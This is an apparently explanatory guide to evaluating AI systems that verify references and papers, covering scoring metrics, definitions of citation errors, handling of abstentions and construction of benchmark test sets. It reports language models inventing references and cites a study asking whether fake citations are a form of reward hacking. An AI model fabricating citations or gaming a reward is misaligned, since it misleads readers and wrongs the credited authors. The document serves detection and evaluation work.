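# How to Evaluate AI Agents That Verify References, Claims and Research Papers

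## What AI verifiers check and how their verdicts are scored

An AI verifier is a system, usually built on a large language model, that takes a reference, claim, paper or result from the scientific literature and returns a verdict on whether it is sound. Two large conferences, ICLR 2026 in machine learning and ACL in computational linguistics, have rejected papers after automated checks flagged references and people confirmed the faults. A wrong flag can therefore harm an author, and a miss lets a fabricated reference into the published record.

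Developers tend to sum up a verifier's performance in one or two percentages. The same set of verdicts can yield 27% or 95%, depending on which percentage they choose, so understanding an accuracy claim mostly means finding out which numerator and denominator they used.

### Four verification tasks

Most of the verifiers discussed below check whether a cited work exists and whether its title, authors, venue, year and identifiers are correct. Public records are enough to settle most of these cases. Janse van Rensburg (2025), in *AI-Powered Citation Auditing*, ran an agent over 30 academic documents and found errors including a source listed as a 2003 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that *JAMA* had published in 2019. A reader who follows that reference will not find the work, even though it exists.

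Another task is to decide whether a source supports the claim that cites it. A paper might make a statement about children and cite a trial that enrolled only adults. That citation fails even if every bibliographic detail is correct, and a database of titles and authors cannot reveal the problem. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of the citations that language models produce, a database check agreed with blind human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. They disagreed partly because the check could not assess whether a source supported the claim, and partly because it could not distinguish a work that does not exist from one that its databases do not cover.

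A verifier can also look for errors inside a paper. Suppose 20 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 5, and the paper reports an average of 3.47. That average is impossible, because a total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50. The verifier has to find an error like this before it can judge it. A verdict of "no error" applies to the whole paper, so it is wrong if the paper contains an error that nobody has noticed yet.

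Finally, a verifier can try to reproduce a result, for example by running the code released with a paper and comparing the output with the published table. The material needed for this is often incomplete. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 AI systems that carry out research and found that 83% had public code but only 38% had the random seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a run. A seed fixes a program's random choices. Without it, a rerun may give a slightly different number, and someone has to decide how large a difference counts as failure.

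### What an agent adds to a single model call

The simplest verifier is one call to a language model, which receives the text of a reference and answers from what it learned in training. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested twelve models this way. An agent can query a database, open a link, search the web or run code before it answers. It also chooses its own next step, which is how Ding and colleagues distinguish agents from single-shot prompting. Databases and web search are most useful for checking references, while code is most useful for reproducing results and checking arithmetic.

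Tools can improve one aspect of performance while worsening another. When Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.1 up to five database lookups per reference, it caught 96.7% of the faulty references, up from 83.7%, but also wrongly flagged 47.8% of the sound ones, up from 41.1%. The agent tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, and real papers are routinely missing from one database or another. Performance therefore depends a good deal on how the system handles an empty search result.

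A common remedy is to escalate only the references that a first check can't confirm. RefChecker, which Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem built to audit conference papers (*Phantom References*, 2026), consults several bibliographic sources first and sends only unresolved references to web search. One conference-wide scan cost about four cents per paper. The weakness of escalation is that references that pass the first stage are not checked again. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, the study of model-produced citations, used this design. A language model with web access re-examined the 31,980 citations that the database check had failed to confirm, and the study accepted the confirmed ones without rechecking them. That shortcut had worked on earlier data, but the paper reports that it failed on the new collection.

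### One reference from extraction to verdict

"Attention Is All You Need" is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Kim and colleagues give "Attention Is All You Want" as an example of a near-miss title. Suppose a manuscript cites the 2017 paper under that title, with the right authors and venue and a working DOI (a permanent identifier that links to the publisher's record). *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes a verifier, CiteTracer, that would handle this citation in four steps.

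Verification begins with extracting the reference. Software locates it on the PDF page and transcribes it, then a language model compares the transcription with an image of the page and splits the reference into title, authors, venue, year and other fields. Errors at this stage matter because a misread name looks the same as a fabricated one in later checks. In tests by Li and colleagues, a parser based on fixed rules got the authors right for 85.6% of references, and a second reading by a language model raised that to 98.2%.

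CiteTracer starts with the source that takes the fewest resources to search. It searches its stored records first, then follows any links in the reference, then queries eight scholarly sources in parallel, and finally searches the general web. It stops as soon as the evidence supports a sound verdict. In this case, the DOI leads to the real paper's record, but the titles do not match, so the search continues.

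Before comparing references, CiteTracer removes harmless differences such as capitalization, punctuation and known venue abbreviations. It then marks each field as a match, a mismatch or missing. Here the authors, venue and DOI match, but the title does not. A verifier that only tested whether the DOI leads somewhere would have passed this reference, and loose matching could pass it too. The verifier in *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) immediately accepts a reference if its numerical similarity to a stored, verified record exceeds 0.92, and a reference with one changed word may well stay above that threshold.

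In the last step, CiteTracer passes the reference by rule if every field matches. Otherwise it sends the reference to one of three language-model judges, each specialised in one class of verdict. CiteTracer should mark the reference with the near-miss title as faulty, name the title as the wrong field and attach the real record. Li and colleagues want a person to confirm each flag before any editorial decision, because parsing errors and gaps in the databases can lead to wrong accusations.

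### The four outcomes

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 references, of which 20 are faulty. It flags 18 of the 20 faulty references and 49 of the 980 sound ones. Each reference falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is faulty and whether the verifier flagged it.

| | Faulty reference | Sound reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier flags it | 18 (true positives) | 49 (false positives) | 67 |
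| Verifier marks it as verified | 2 (false negatives) | 931 (true negatives) | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Filling in this table requires a reference label for every item as well as the verdicts. A reference label is the answer used to determine whether a verdict counts as right, and it can come from a person, a database or the way the test was built. Once every item has a label, the usual measures can be calculated by simple division.

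| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | faulty items ÷ all items | 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2% |
| Accuracy | right verdicts ÷ all items | (18 + 931) ÷ 1,000 = 94.9% |
| Detection rate (recall, sensitivity) | flagged faulty items ÷ all faulty items | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% |
| False-positive rate (one minus specificity) | flagged sound items ÷ all sound items | 49 ÷ 980 = 5% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | right flags ÷ all flags | 18 ÷ 67 = 27% |
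| Verification rate | items marked as verified ÷ all items | 933 ÷ 1,000 = 93.3% |

Accuracy is the least helpful of these measures when faults are rare. A program that marked all 1,000 references as verified without reading them would score 98%, three points higher than the verifier in the example, but would catch none of the faulty references.

The detection rate has the opposite weakness. A verifier can raise it by flagging almost everything, so the detection rate and the false-positive rate need to be read together. Shi and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2,500 faulty and 3,586 sound references. It flagged 2,475 of the faulty ones, a detection rate of 99%, but also 3,364 of the sound ones, a false-positive rate of 93.8%.

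Precision shows how much of a reviewer's work goes to real faults. In the example, the reviewer opens 67 flagged cases and finds 49 false alarms, even though the verifier wrongly flags only one sound reference in twenty, because sound references outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1. The 2% prevalence is a reasonable choice. Kim and colleagues treat the same figure as realistic for a conference, and Russinovich and colleagues, who count only non-existent works and badly wrong author lists, usually found less than 1% in accepted papers.

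Unlike the others, the verification rate can be computed without knowing which references are faulty. In the example, the 933 verified references include two faulty ones and leave out 49 sound ones, but the rate does not reflect either error. Janse van Rensburg reports a verification rate of 91.7% on 24 published papers as the main result.

The false-positive rate also depends on the denominator. Janse van Rensburg reports a rate below 0.5%, calculated by dividing fewer than five wrong flags by all 1,212 references in those papers rather than by only the sound ones. This makes little difference when nearly all references are sound. In the example, it would lower the rate from 5.0% to 4.9%. In a test set where half the items are faulty, it would halve the rate.

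### Which verdict counts as positive

Studies differ on which verdict they call "positive." Kim and colleagues and Shi and colleagues treat a flag as the positive result, much as a medical test is positive when it finds the disease. Others treat a confirmed reference as the positive result. Under that convention, the same verdicts from the example verifier give a precision of 931 ÷ 933, or 99.8%, instead of 27%.

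*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) follows the second convention, counting a confirmed reference as the positive result. Naser tested a pipeline that checks references against three databases by having a language model with web search re-examine 75 references the pipeline had confirmed and 75 it had flagged as fabricated. All 75 confirmed references were real, which Naser reports as 100% precision. Eight of the flagged references (10.7%) were also real, and Naser counts these as false negatives. If a flag is the positive result instead, those eight are false positives and the pipeline's precision is at most 67 ÷ 75, or 89.3%. It could be lower because the re-examination also allowed the answer "plausible but unverifiable". The 10.7% is a share of the flagged references, so it doesn't directly measure how many real references the pipeline would wrongly flag.

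From here on, "positive" means "flagged as faulty", and figures from studies with the opposite convention appear in converted form.

### Verdicts of "uncertain"

Many verifiers can abstain, which means declining to give a definite verdict. A verifier's coverage is the share of items on which it does give one. Abstaining is often reasonable, such as when a reference names an author as Kate but the databases list Katherine, or when no database records the page numbers. Li and colleagues put such cases in a separate class, "potential".

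The four-cell table has no place for these verdicts, so the scorer needs a rule for counting them. Suppose the verifier in the example becomes more cautious and answers "uncertain" for 44 references: 4 of the faulty ones it had caught, 20 of the sound ones it had wrongly flagged, and 20 of the sound ones it had verified. Coverage is now 95.6%, and the other figures depend on the rule.

| Treatment of the 44 abstentions | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
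|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 14 ÷ 16 = 87.5% | 29 ÷ 940 = 3.1% | 14 ÷ 43 = 33% |
| Count them as verified | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% | 29 ÷ 980 = 3.0% | 14 ÷ 43 = 33% |
| Count them as flags | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% | 69 ÷ 980 = 7.0% | 18 ÷ 87 = 21% |

The effect can be as large in practice. Kim and colleagues tested their own rule-based tool, bibtex-updater, which abstains on about 14% of references. Its detection rate is 82.0% if abstentions count as verified and 99.2% if they are excluded. *HALLMARK* discloses that its main results table counts abstentions as verified for this tool but excludes them for language models, which favours the models. Counting abstentions as flags makes sense if a person will check every uncertain case anyway, while counting them as verified suits a system that acts only on definite flags.

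*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false content in texts and in the records of AI agents, instead awards half a point for "uncertain" when it computes accuracy. The cautious verifier above would score 94.7%. The half point is meant to make "uncertain" worth more than a wrong guess, but the incentive is weak because there are only two possible answers. A verifier that always picks the answer it considers likelier will be right at least half the time on average, provided its judgment is no worse than chance, so guessing scores at least as well as abstaining.

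## Deciding what counts as an error

An evaluator needs a definition of a faulty reference before it can sort references into faulty and sound. The 2017 transformer paper, for example, appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A manuscript might cite it with the right title, authors and year but name a different conference, ICML, as the venue. A reader who searches for the title will still find the paper in seconds, even though one statement in the reference is false.

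If a verifier flags this reference, the verdict is a true positive for an evaluator who counts wrong venues as errors, but a false positive for one who counts only invented works. Evaluators therefore have to define an error before they label the references, and preferably before anyone has seen how the verifiers perform, because a developer who has seen the results can choose the definition that favours a particular tool.

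### Definitions in use

Russinovich and colleagues use one of the narrowest definitions. They count a reference as hallucinated (the usual word for references that a language model has made up) only if the work does not exist or the author list is substantially wrong. They exclude differences in venue or year, minor name variants, and changes in publication status, such as a preprint that later appeared in a journal. Under this definition, the reference that gives the wrong venue for the transformer paper is sound.

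ICML makes a similar distinction. Under its 2026 instructions for area chairs, who each oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, a real but wrong venue is only a mistake to mention to the authors. So are a few missing or misspelled authors, and even an author list that belongs to another paper, since that is a common error in BibTeX, a widely used reference format. A reference counts as hallucinated if there is no trace of its venue existing or if it adds authors who had no part in the work.

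Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, searched computing-education papers for hallucinated references and counted only those with verifiably fabricated details. A reference with missing authors or no venue passed if everything it did state was correct. As written, this definition could cover a wrong venue, but they applied it more narrowly. When a title matched a record in the ACM Digital Library, a large archive of computing papers, they looked further only if the listed authors were inconsistent, so they would rarely have found a wrong venue.

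The same study illustrates how much the definition matters. Two coders first sorted 828 matched references under a scheme adapted from Li and colleagues and classed 225 as having errors in the author list. Most of these only omitted one or more authors. The 225 were then tested for verifiable fabrication along with 239 references whose titles had no match, and only 30 of the 464 met the test.

For Shi and colleagues, one inconsistent field is enough. Their rule multiplies five terms:

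S = c(title) × c(authors) × c(identifier) × c(venue) × c(year)

Each c equals 1 if the field agrees with the retrieved record and 0 if it does not. One wrong field makes the product 0, so a reference with only the venue wrong (1 × 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 = 0) counts as fake, as a complete invention would. A reference with no matching record also counts as fake.

A lot then depends on what "agrees" means. Shi and colleagues match titles strictly, allow normal variation in authors' names, and tolerate differences in venue and year between a preprint and its published version. The formula for their verifier's final judgment has no term for the year, so the verifier could accept a reference whose only error is a wrong year, even though their definition counts that as an error.

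Li and colleagues keep the errors apart. They use 12 codes in three classes.

| Class | Code | Condition of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Real | R1 | Identical to the official record |
| Real | R2 | Harmless difference in form, such as an abbreviated venue or an author's initial |
| Real | R3 | Long author list shortened with "et al." |
| Potential | P1 | Nickname, spelling variant or transliteration of an author's name |
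| Potential | P2 | Non-academic source, such as a blog post or code repository |
| Potential | P3 | Volume, pages, publisher or location that no source confirms or contradicts |
| Hallucinated | H1 | Wrong title |
| Hallucinated | H2 | Wrong author list, including missing, added or reordered authors |
| Hallucinated | H3 | Wrong venue |
| Hallucinated | H4 | Wrong year |
| Hallucinated | H5 | Identifier that leads nowhere or to another work |
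| Hallucinated | H6 | Volume, pages, publisher or location that a record contradicts |

The transformer paper cited with the wrong venue gets code H3 and counts as hallucinated. A reader who finds that too harsh can move H3 to another class and recount, which would be impossible if references were labeled only real or fake.

The definitions diverge on other common errors too. The table below adds a reference that omits one co-author without writing "et al."

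| Definition | Wrong venue | One co-author missing |
|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and colleagues | Sound | Sound unless the mismatch is "substantial" |
| ICML | Sound, with a note to the authors | Sound, with a note to the authors |
| Denny and colleagues | Sound in practice | Sound |
| Shi and colleagues | Faulty | Faulty |
| Li and colleagues | Faulty (H3) | Faulty (H2) |

Some conferences have not publicly settled what counts as an error. ICLR put non-existent works and "egregiously incorrect" details in one category when it described its 2026 screening. ACL's chairs mentioned only non-existent literature and did not explain how they treat wrong details in references to real works.

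### How the definition changes the ranking

Kim and colleagues measured how this choice affects a comparison of verifiers. Their benchmark, HALLMARK, has 14 types of faulty reference. In four of them, the cited work exists but the reference has one of these faults: a wrong venue, a preprint presented as a conference paper, an author list shortened without any indication, or a preprint with both a wrong venue and a shifted year. These four types make up 139 of the 519 faulty references in the test split they used.

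They scored 20 configurations of verifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four cells of the outcome table:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and TN and FN are the numbers of true and false negatives. A perfect verifier scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. The example verifier, with 18 true positives and 49 false positives, scores 0.48.

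The two configurations that matter most here are the rule-based bibtex-updater and a cascade that runs bibtex-updater first, then passes the references it cannot settle to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model that can look things up. Kim and colleagues scored every configuration under three treatments of the four types.

| Treatment of real works with wrong details | Cascade | bibtex-updater |
|---|---|---|
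| Faulty, so a flag is right | 0.941 | 0.738 |
| Left out of the test | 0.936 | 0.845 |
| Sound, so a flag is a false accusation | 0.668 | 0.688 |

Under the last treatment, bibtex-updater moves from fourth place to first, and 16 of the 20 configurations change rank. This happens because the cascade flags 99.3% of the references in these four types, while bibtex-updater flags 59.7%. The effect on false-positive rates can be roughly estimated from the published rates. Counting the 139 references as sound raises the number of sound references from 312 to 451. The cascade flags about 138 of the 139, so its false-positive rate rises from about 6% to about 35%, while bibtex-updater's rises from 8% to about 24%.

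The new leader is ahead by only 0.02, a small margin for a test of 831 references. The finding that the cascade lost its 0.20 lead is more reliable. Both tools also have an advantage on this benchmark, because Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside it.

An agent may catch some cases of these four types without checking anything. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on surface features such as the length of the text and the number of authors, with no access to a database. It caught 38.8% of the cases, at a false-positive rate of 9.6%.

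Kim and colleagues recommend that a conference chair looking for fabricated references use the scores that leave out the four types. The cascade keeps its lead on those scores. Their recommendation is reasonable if a flag on a wrong venue creates no work for the chair, for example because the software passes it to the author as a suggested correction. If the chair has to open every flag, the scores that count such flags as false accusations are closer to the chair's situation. A copy-editor wants all 14 types flagged and should use the original scores.

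Even the split between four types and ten is debatable. Kim and colleagues describe the other ten as covering works that do not exist, but one of these types pairs a real paper with another real paper's author list. Under ICML's instructions, that counts as a formatting slip. Because HALLMARK labels each type, a conference that follows ICML can reclassify this one as well and score the tools again.

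### "Not found" and "does not exist"

Every definition that covers invented works needs a way to establish that a work does not exist. Searching some databases is the easiest method, but an empty result is not proof, as *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows. The paper's first version reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be resolved, and presented this as evidence of widespread fabrication. İlter then re-audited the same papers, reading the references from the source files instead of the PDFs and searching by hand for those that remained unresolved. None of the 939 citations in the original "phantom" group was a fabricated reference.

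Software faults produced much of the original figure. A search pattern captured extra text after valid DOIs, so real identifiers failed to resolve. The extraction step also recovered no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. The second audit found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14%. The first audit had missed all 13, including nine in papers that it had read as having no citations.

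A reference can also be unsound even if a search finds a record for it. Nine of the 13 fabrications combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and two of those nine included the real work's correct arXiv identifier. An automated comparison of authors caught only two of the nine.

The databases themselves contain errors. Denny and colleagues traced 229 of their 828 apparent author problems to the archive, whose copy of the reference was wrong although the published PDF had it right. In one case the archive had split the surname Chesñevar into "Ches nevar".

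A contradiction is much stronger evidence of an error than an empty search. Denny and colleagues found a reference to a paper beginning on page 974 of a 2023 conference proceedings, but no paper in that volume begins on that page. The contents of a proceedings volume are a complete list, so a paper's absence from it is evidence that the reference is wrong. No comparable list exists for technical reports or small workshops, so an empty search for one of those may only mean that nobody indexed the work.

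A verifier with two verdicts has to force these cases into "real" or "fake". Li and colleagues' scheme has a third class meant for them. Suppose a reference gives a volume number for a conference paper. If a database lists a different volume, the code is H6 and the reference is hallucinated. If no database lists a volume, the code is P3, which belongs to the third class, and a person should look at the reference.

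The correct label therefore depends on the available evidence as well as on the truth. Li and colleagues made their P3 test items by inventing a detail that no source records. A verifier that labels such an item hallucinated is factually right, but the scheme counts this as an error because the verifier had no grounds for the verdict. GPT-5.5 labeled 174 of 271 "potential" references hallucinated, and at least 154 of those had invented details of this kind. The result is better evidence that GPT-5.5 labels references hallucinated without proof than that it misjudges them.

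The "potential" class covers missing details and non-academic sources, but CiteTracer sends an academic reference with no evidence at all to the judge that handles hallucinated cases. An obscure but real workshop paper could end up there. Kim and colleagues suggest a more cautious policy of flagging a reference if a record contradicts it or all the databases lack it, and sending it to a person if only one database lacks it. Even absence from all of them is weak evidence against a reference if none of them collects that kind of work.

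### Strict or narrow

One argument for a strict definition is that wrong details harm readers and authors. Li and colleagues point out that they deny the real authors credit, can stop a reader from reaching the source, and spread when search engines pick up the faulty entry. Denny and colleagues found a reference that gave the correct title and DOI of a 2023 paper on AI code generation but credited it to three prominent researchers who had not written it. A reader can still find the paper, but the credit goes to the wrong people, who probably do not know. With a strict rule, the labeller also doesn't have to decide when a mismatch becomes "substantial".

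The drawback of a strict definition is the number of flags it produces. In CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, researchers estimate that about one in four medical-journal references contains some error. At that rate, a verifier that applied a strict definition perfectly would flag about ten references in a list of 40. A chair looking for an invented source would have to search for it among flags for minor errors such as wrong page numbers.

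The argument for a narrow definition is that a conference makes a serious charge when it rejects a paper, and a typo does not justify that charge. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, explains that research misconduct includes an element of intent, so PLOS does not automatically treat even fabricated references as misconduct. The NeurIPS board, quoted in the blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), makes the related point that an author may have given a language model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference, and that the resulting error does not necessarily invalidate the paper.

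These arguments are mostly about what the consequences of an error should be, which evaluators don't have to decide when labelling. Labellers can record every wrong field and the type of error, and each user can then decide which types count as faults. This takes more work than a yes-or-no label, but it lets a copy-editor and a conference chair use the same test set.

### Decisions to write down before labelling

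Errors can be counted by field, reference, claim or paper, and the choice changes the total. When Li and colleagues ran CiteTracer on fabricated references from rejected papers, each one it caught had 2.24 kinds of error on average, so a count of fields would be more than twice a count of references. Russinovich and colleagues usually found that fewer than 1% of references were hallucinated, yet roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two hallucinated references. No fixed factor converts the rate per reference into the rate per paper, because errors cluster. Of the 13 fabricated references İlter found, 11 came from two papers.

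If evaluators label individual claims, the labelling guide should include a rule for sentences that make two claims when the source supports only one. If they label whole papers, the guide needs a threshold for flagging a paper. ICML told area chairs to report a paper with two hallucinated references, or with one plus other signs of careless AI use, whereas ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference.

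Each field of a reference needs its own rule for how much difference to tolerate, with examples of borderline cases. Under ICML's instructions, a minor difference in the title is not evidence of hallucination, so "Attention Is All You Want" might pass. Li and colleagues would label it H1, and they also count a year that is off by one as an error. A word such as "substantial" should be defined with a number, for instance the share of listed authors who must appear in the record.

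References to preprints are hard to judge because one work can have several legitimate versions with different years and venues. A workable rule is to accept a reference to any version that exists, as long as the venue and year belong to the same version. Under this rule, a reference to a preprint could correctly list the conference where the work later appeared, but listing a conference where it never appeared would be an error.

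Translations need a similar allowance. ICLR's checker flagged a reference because the authors had translated a non-English title into English. Li and colleagues instruct their verifier to accept official translations of venue names, but an author's own translation of a title will match no record. Labellers should look for the original title before calling the work missing.

For unindexed works, the guide should list the sources that labellers must search and state which label applies if none of them lists the work. A missing DOI should not count against a reference, since just over half of the sound references in HALLMARK's two public splits have none. ICML accepts generic references to things that exist but have no formal document, such as "GPT-4o, OpenAI et al. 2024". If evaluators leave out references that nobody can check, they should report how many. İlter's rate of 0.14% leaves out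 269 of the 9,281 references in the audit.

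## Building the test set: faulty items, sound items and trustworthy labels

After defining an error in writing, an evaluator needs faulty references to measure the detection rate, sound references to measure the false-positive rate, and a label for each that is reliable enough to trust when a verifier disagrees with it. Three recent benchmarks took different approaches.

| Benchmark | Faulty | Sound | Origin of the faulty references |
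|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, edited set | 2,500 | 3,586 | Edits of correct records |
| Shi and colleagues, natural set | 467 | 2,889 | Errors found in manuscripts |
| Li and colleagues, edited set | 1,156 | 1,023 | Edits of correct records |
| Li and colleagues, natural set | 957 | 0 | Rejected conference submissions |
| Kim and colleagues, main set | 1,490 | 1,036 | Mostly edits, with 108 natural errors |
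| Kim and colleagues, ChatGPT set | 169 | 172 | References written by ChatGPT |

The edited set from Li and colleagues also has 271 references in their "potential" class.

### Where faulty references come from

Errors that people have confirmed in real papers most closely match what a verifier will meet in use. Li and colleagues took 957 such errors from papers that conferences had rejected for fabricated references. Of these, 807 came from 647 ICLR 2026 submissions and 150 from 41 submissions to an unnamed conference. They use the program chairs' verdict as the label. Because the set has no sound references, it can only measure the detection rate.

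Natural errors take a lot of work to find. İlter's second audit found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or one in 693. An evaluator would need to check about 69,000 references from similar papers to collect 100 examples. Shi and colleagues checked manuscripts by hand and found 467 faulty references, but they describe the work as too laborious to scale up.

Editing correct records takes much less work. Shi and colleagues edited 2,500 references, changing the title in 1,000, the authors in 1,000, and the venue, year or identifier in 500. Some title edits swap one technical term for a related one, and others replace the whole title with an invented one on the same topic. Author edits range from dropping one name to making up the entire list. The evaluator knows which field is wrong and can produce as many examples of each error as the test needs.

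Edits still need checking. Li and colleagues had a language model propose each new value, used a fixed program to ensure that only the intended field changed, and then ran further checks on the results. They kept 2,450 of 3,100 items.

An evaluator can also ask a chatbot for references and check them. William Walters and Esther Wilder had ChatGPT write 84 short literature reviews on 42 topics with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then verified all 636 references by hand. Of the references, 55% from GPT-3.5 and 18% from GPT-4 were fabricated. Kim and colleagues built a test set of 341 references from the journal articles among them. In this set, 169 references count as faulty: 139 invented works, 13 wrong titles, 12 wrong author lists and 5 wrong journals. ChatGPT also produced the 172 sound references, so both halves of the set come from the same process, which is rare and useful.

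References from chatbots go out of date as test items, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% of the faulty references from GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those from GPT-4, which invents fewer works and more often lists the wrong authors for a real one. Both GPT models are now several generations old, and newer models may make even subtler errors.

Reusing someone else's data can introduce new errors. In the first conversion of the ChatGPT references, a parsing bug dropped the last author from some of them. This raised both the detection rate and the false-positive rate of the rule-based tool bibtex-updater. Kim and colleagues found the bug only by checking the tool's false positives and misses one by one.

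### Whether edited references can stand in for natural ones

Most of the evidence for using edited references comes from one comparison by Shi and colleagues. GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught 72.4% of both their edited references (1,809 of 2,500) and their natural ones (338 of 467). A chi-square test gave no evidence that the two rates differ by more than chance would explain (p = 0.994). Shi and colleagues take this as support for using edited references to simulate natural ones.

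The test supports only the claim that one detector caught both kinds about equally often. Two sets of references can differ in many ways and still give one detector the same score, as the results for the study's other verifiers show. The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

| Verifier | Edited faults caught | Natural faults caught | Sound references wrongly flagged, edited set | Sound references wrongly flagged, natural set |
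|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 72.4% | 17.4% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 75.2% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-Next | 50.6% | 50.1% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 78.4% | 0.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 74.7% | 93.8% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 43.5% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Mixtral | 67.0% | 20.3% | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| Verifier by Shi and colleagues | 97.1% | 95.1% | 3.8% | 5.2% |

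Four of the eight caught natural faults 13 to 47 percentage points less often than edited ones. GPTZero's false-positive rate nearly tripled on the natural set, so testing it only on the edited set would have greatly underestimated how often it wrongly flags references from real manuscripts.

Some of the agreement in the table is also hard to explain. For Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mixtral, the rates of wrongly flagged sound references differ by at most 0.04 points between the two sets. With samples of this size, chance alone would normally make the rates differ by half a point or more. The paper does not discuss this. Such a close match is a reason to put less weight on the comparison until someone repeats it.

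Natural fabrications are also more likely than edited references to have several wrong fields. In HALLMARK's public data, Kim and colleagues found that several fields failed a check in 63 of 80 natural fabrications (79%) but in only 118 of 892 edited references (13%). Li and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They found an average of 2.24 kinds of error in natural fabrications, while each faulty reference in their edited set has one wrong field by design.

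A reference with several wrong fields gives a verifier more chances to notice an error. On one of HALLMARK's public splits, bibtex-updater caught 74.7% of the faulty references with one wrong field and all of those with more than one. Sonnet 4.6 caught 87.7% and 95.2%, respectively. A test made of single edits therefore probably understates how often these two verifiers would catch a natural fabrication.

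Other results show the opposite. GPT-5.1, working without tools, caught 84.6% of the edited references but only 65.6% of those that a language model had made up for the benchmark. The same type of error can also be easier or harder to catch depending on its origin. For example, bibtex-updater caught 66 of 67 references in which an edit had swapped in another paper's author list, but only 3 of 12 in which ChatGPT had got a real article's authors wrong. Twelve cases is a small sample, but the gap is large, perhaps because an edit replaces the whole list while ChatGPT may get only some of the names wrong.

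The mix of errors matters as well. HALLMARK has roughly equal numbers of each type, which makes it easier to compare verifiers type by type. Natural fabrications are lopsided: of 72 that Kim and colleagues classified, 40 were complete inventions. An evaluator can adjust for this by weighting each type:

overall detection rate = sum over types of (share of natural faults × detection rate for that type)

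Weighting each type of fabrication by its share of those 72 raises bibtex-updater's detection rate from 82% to about 96%. This figure is rough because the adjustment corrects only the mix of types, and the detection rates for each type still come mostly from edited references.

A test set should include both edited references and naturally occurring fabrications, with separate results for each. Edited references show which fields a verifier fails to check, because everything else in the reference is correct. Estimates of how many fabrications a verifier will catch in a conference's papers should come from the natural ones.

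### Sound references that are hard to confirm

Evaluators tend to put less thought into sound items than into faulty ones, although every false-positive rate is calculated from the sound items. The easy way to collect them is to download records from a database. For HALLMARK, Kim and colleagues accepted a reference as sound only if its title appeared in at least two databases, its authors and venue matched the records, and its DOI, if it had one, worked. These checks make the labels reliable, but they also exclude sound references that a database search would fail to confirm, which are the ones a verifier is most likely to flag wrongly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this favours verifiers built on database lookups.

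Recent papers are the clearest example of what such a set leaves out. In HALLMARK's main test, where nearly all the sound references date from 2021 to 2023, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of them. It wrongly flagged 75.9% of a further 300 sound references from 2024 and 2025. The benchmark also includes 35 real preprints from February 2026, and 15 of the 18 verifiers with published item-level results flagged all of them. A model without search has no information about papers this new, and search only partly helps, because some databases take weeks or months to add a new preprint. Evaluators therefore need to replace the recent items in a test set each time they run the test.

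Missing identifiers also raise the false-positive rate. The same 18 verifiers had an average false-positive rate of 44% on papers from ICML and 9% on papers from CVPR, a computer-vision conference. In HALLMARK's public splits, none of the ICML records has a DOI, while all of the CVPR records do.

References also vary by field. In a set of biomedical and other non-machine-learning papers, bibtex-updater wrongly flagged 37.5% of the sound references. Kim and colleagues attribute much of this to untidy data, such as initials in place of first names and confusion between online and print years. They built a cleaner set of 152 biomedical references from 2021 to 2023, replacing each bibliographic field with the one registered for the DOI. The false-positive rate fell to 11.2%, and the tool abstained on 71% of the sound references. The tool works better on tidy records, but authors also write initials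 and mix up years, so the untidy set may be closer to a real reference list.

Li and colleagues deliberately included some of this variation. Of their 1,023 sound references, 342 have a harmless difference in form, such as an abbreviated venue, and 343 shorten the author list with "et al." A verifier that mistakes these differences for errors will wrongly flag these references.

All three benchmarks provide little evidence about works outside journals and conferences. Li and colleagues left non-academic sources out of their edited set. When Kim and colleagues converted the ChatGPT references, they dropped books, chapters and websites, about 32% of the original collection, because the verifiers they were testing cannot look them up. They also say that their results do not extend to non-English citations or the humanities. A verifier's false-positive rate on such references remains unknown.

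To include these references, an evaluator needs evidence independent of the databases the verifiers use, usually a copy of the work itself.

| Kind of sound reference | Why a verifier may flag it | Evidence for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Published in the last few weeks | Databases have not added it | Copy on the publisher's or preprint server's site |
| Written in another language | Records may list only an English or transliterated title | Copy of the original, or a national library's catalogue |
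| Title translated by the citing author | The translation matches no record | The original, and someone who reads both languages |
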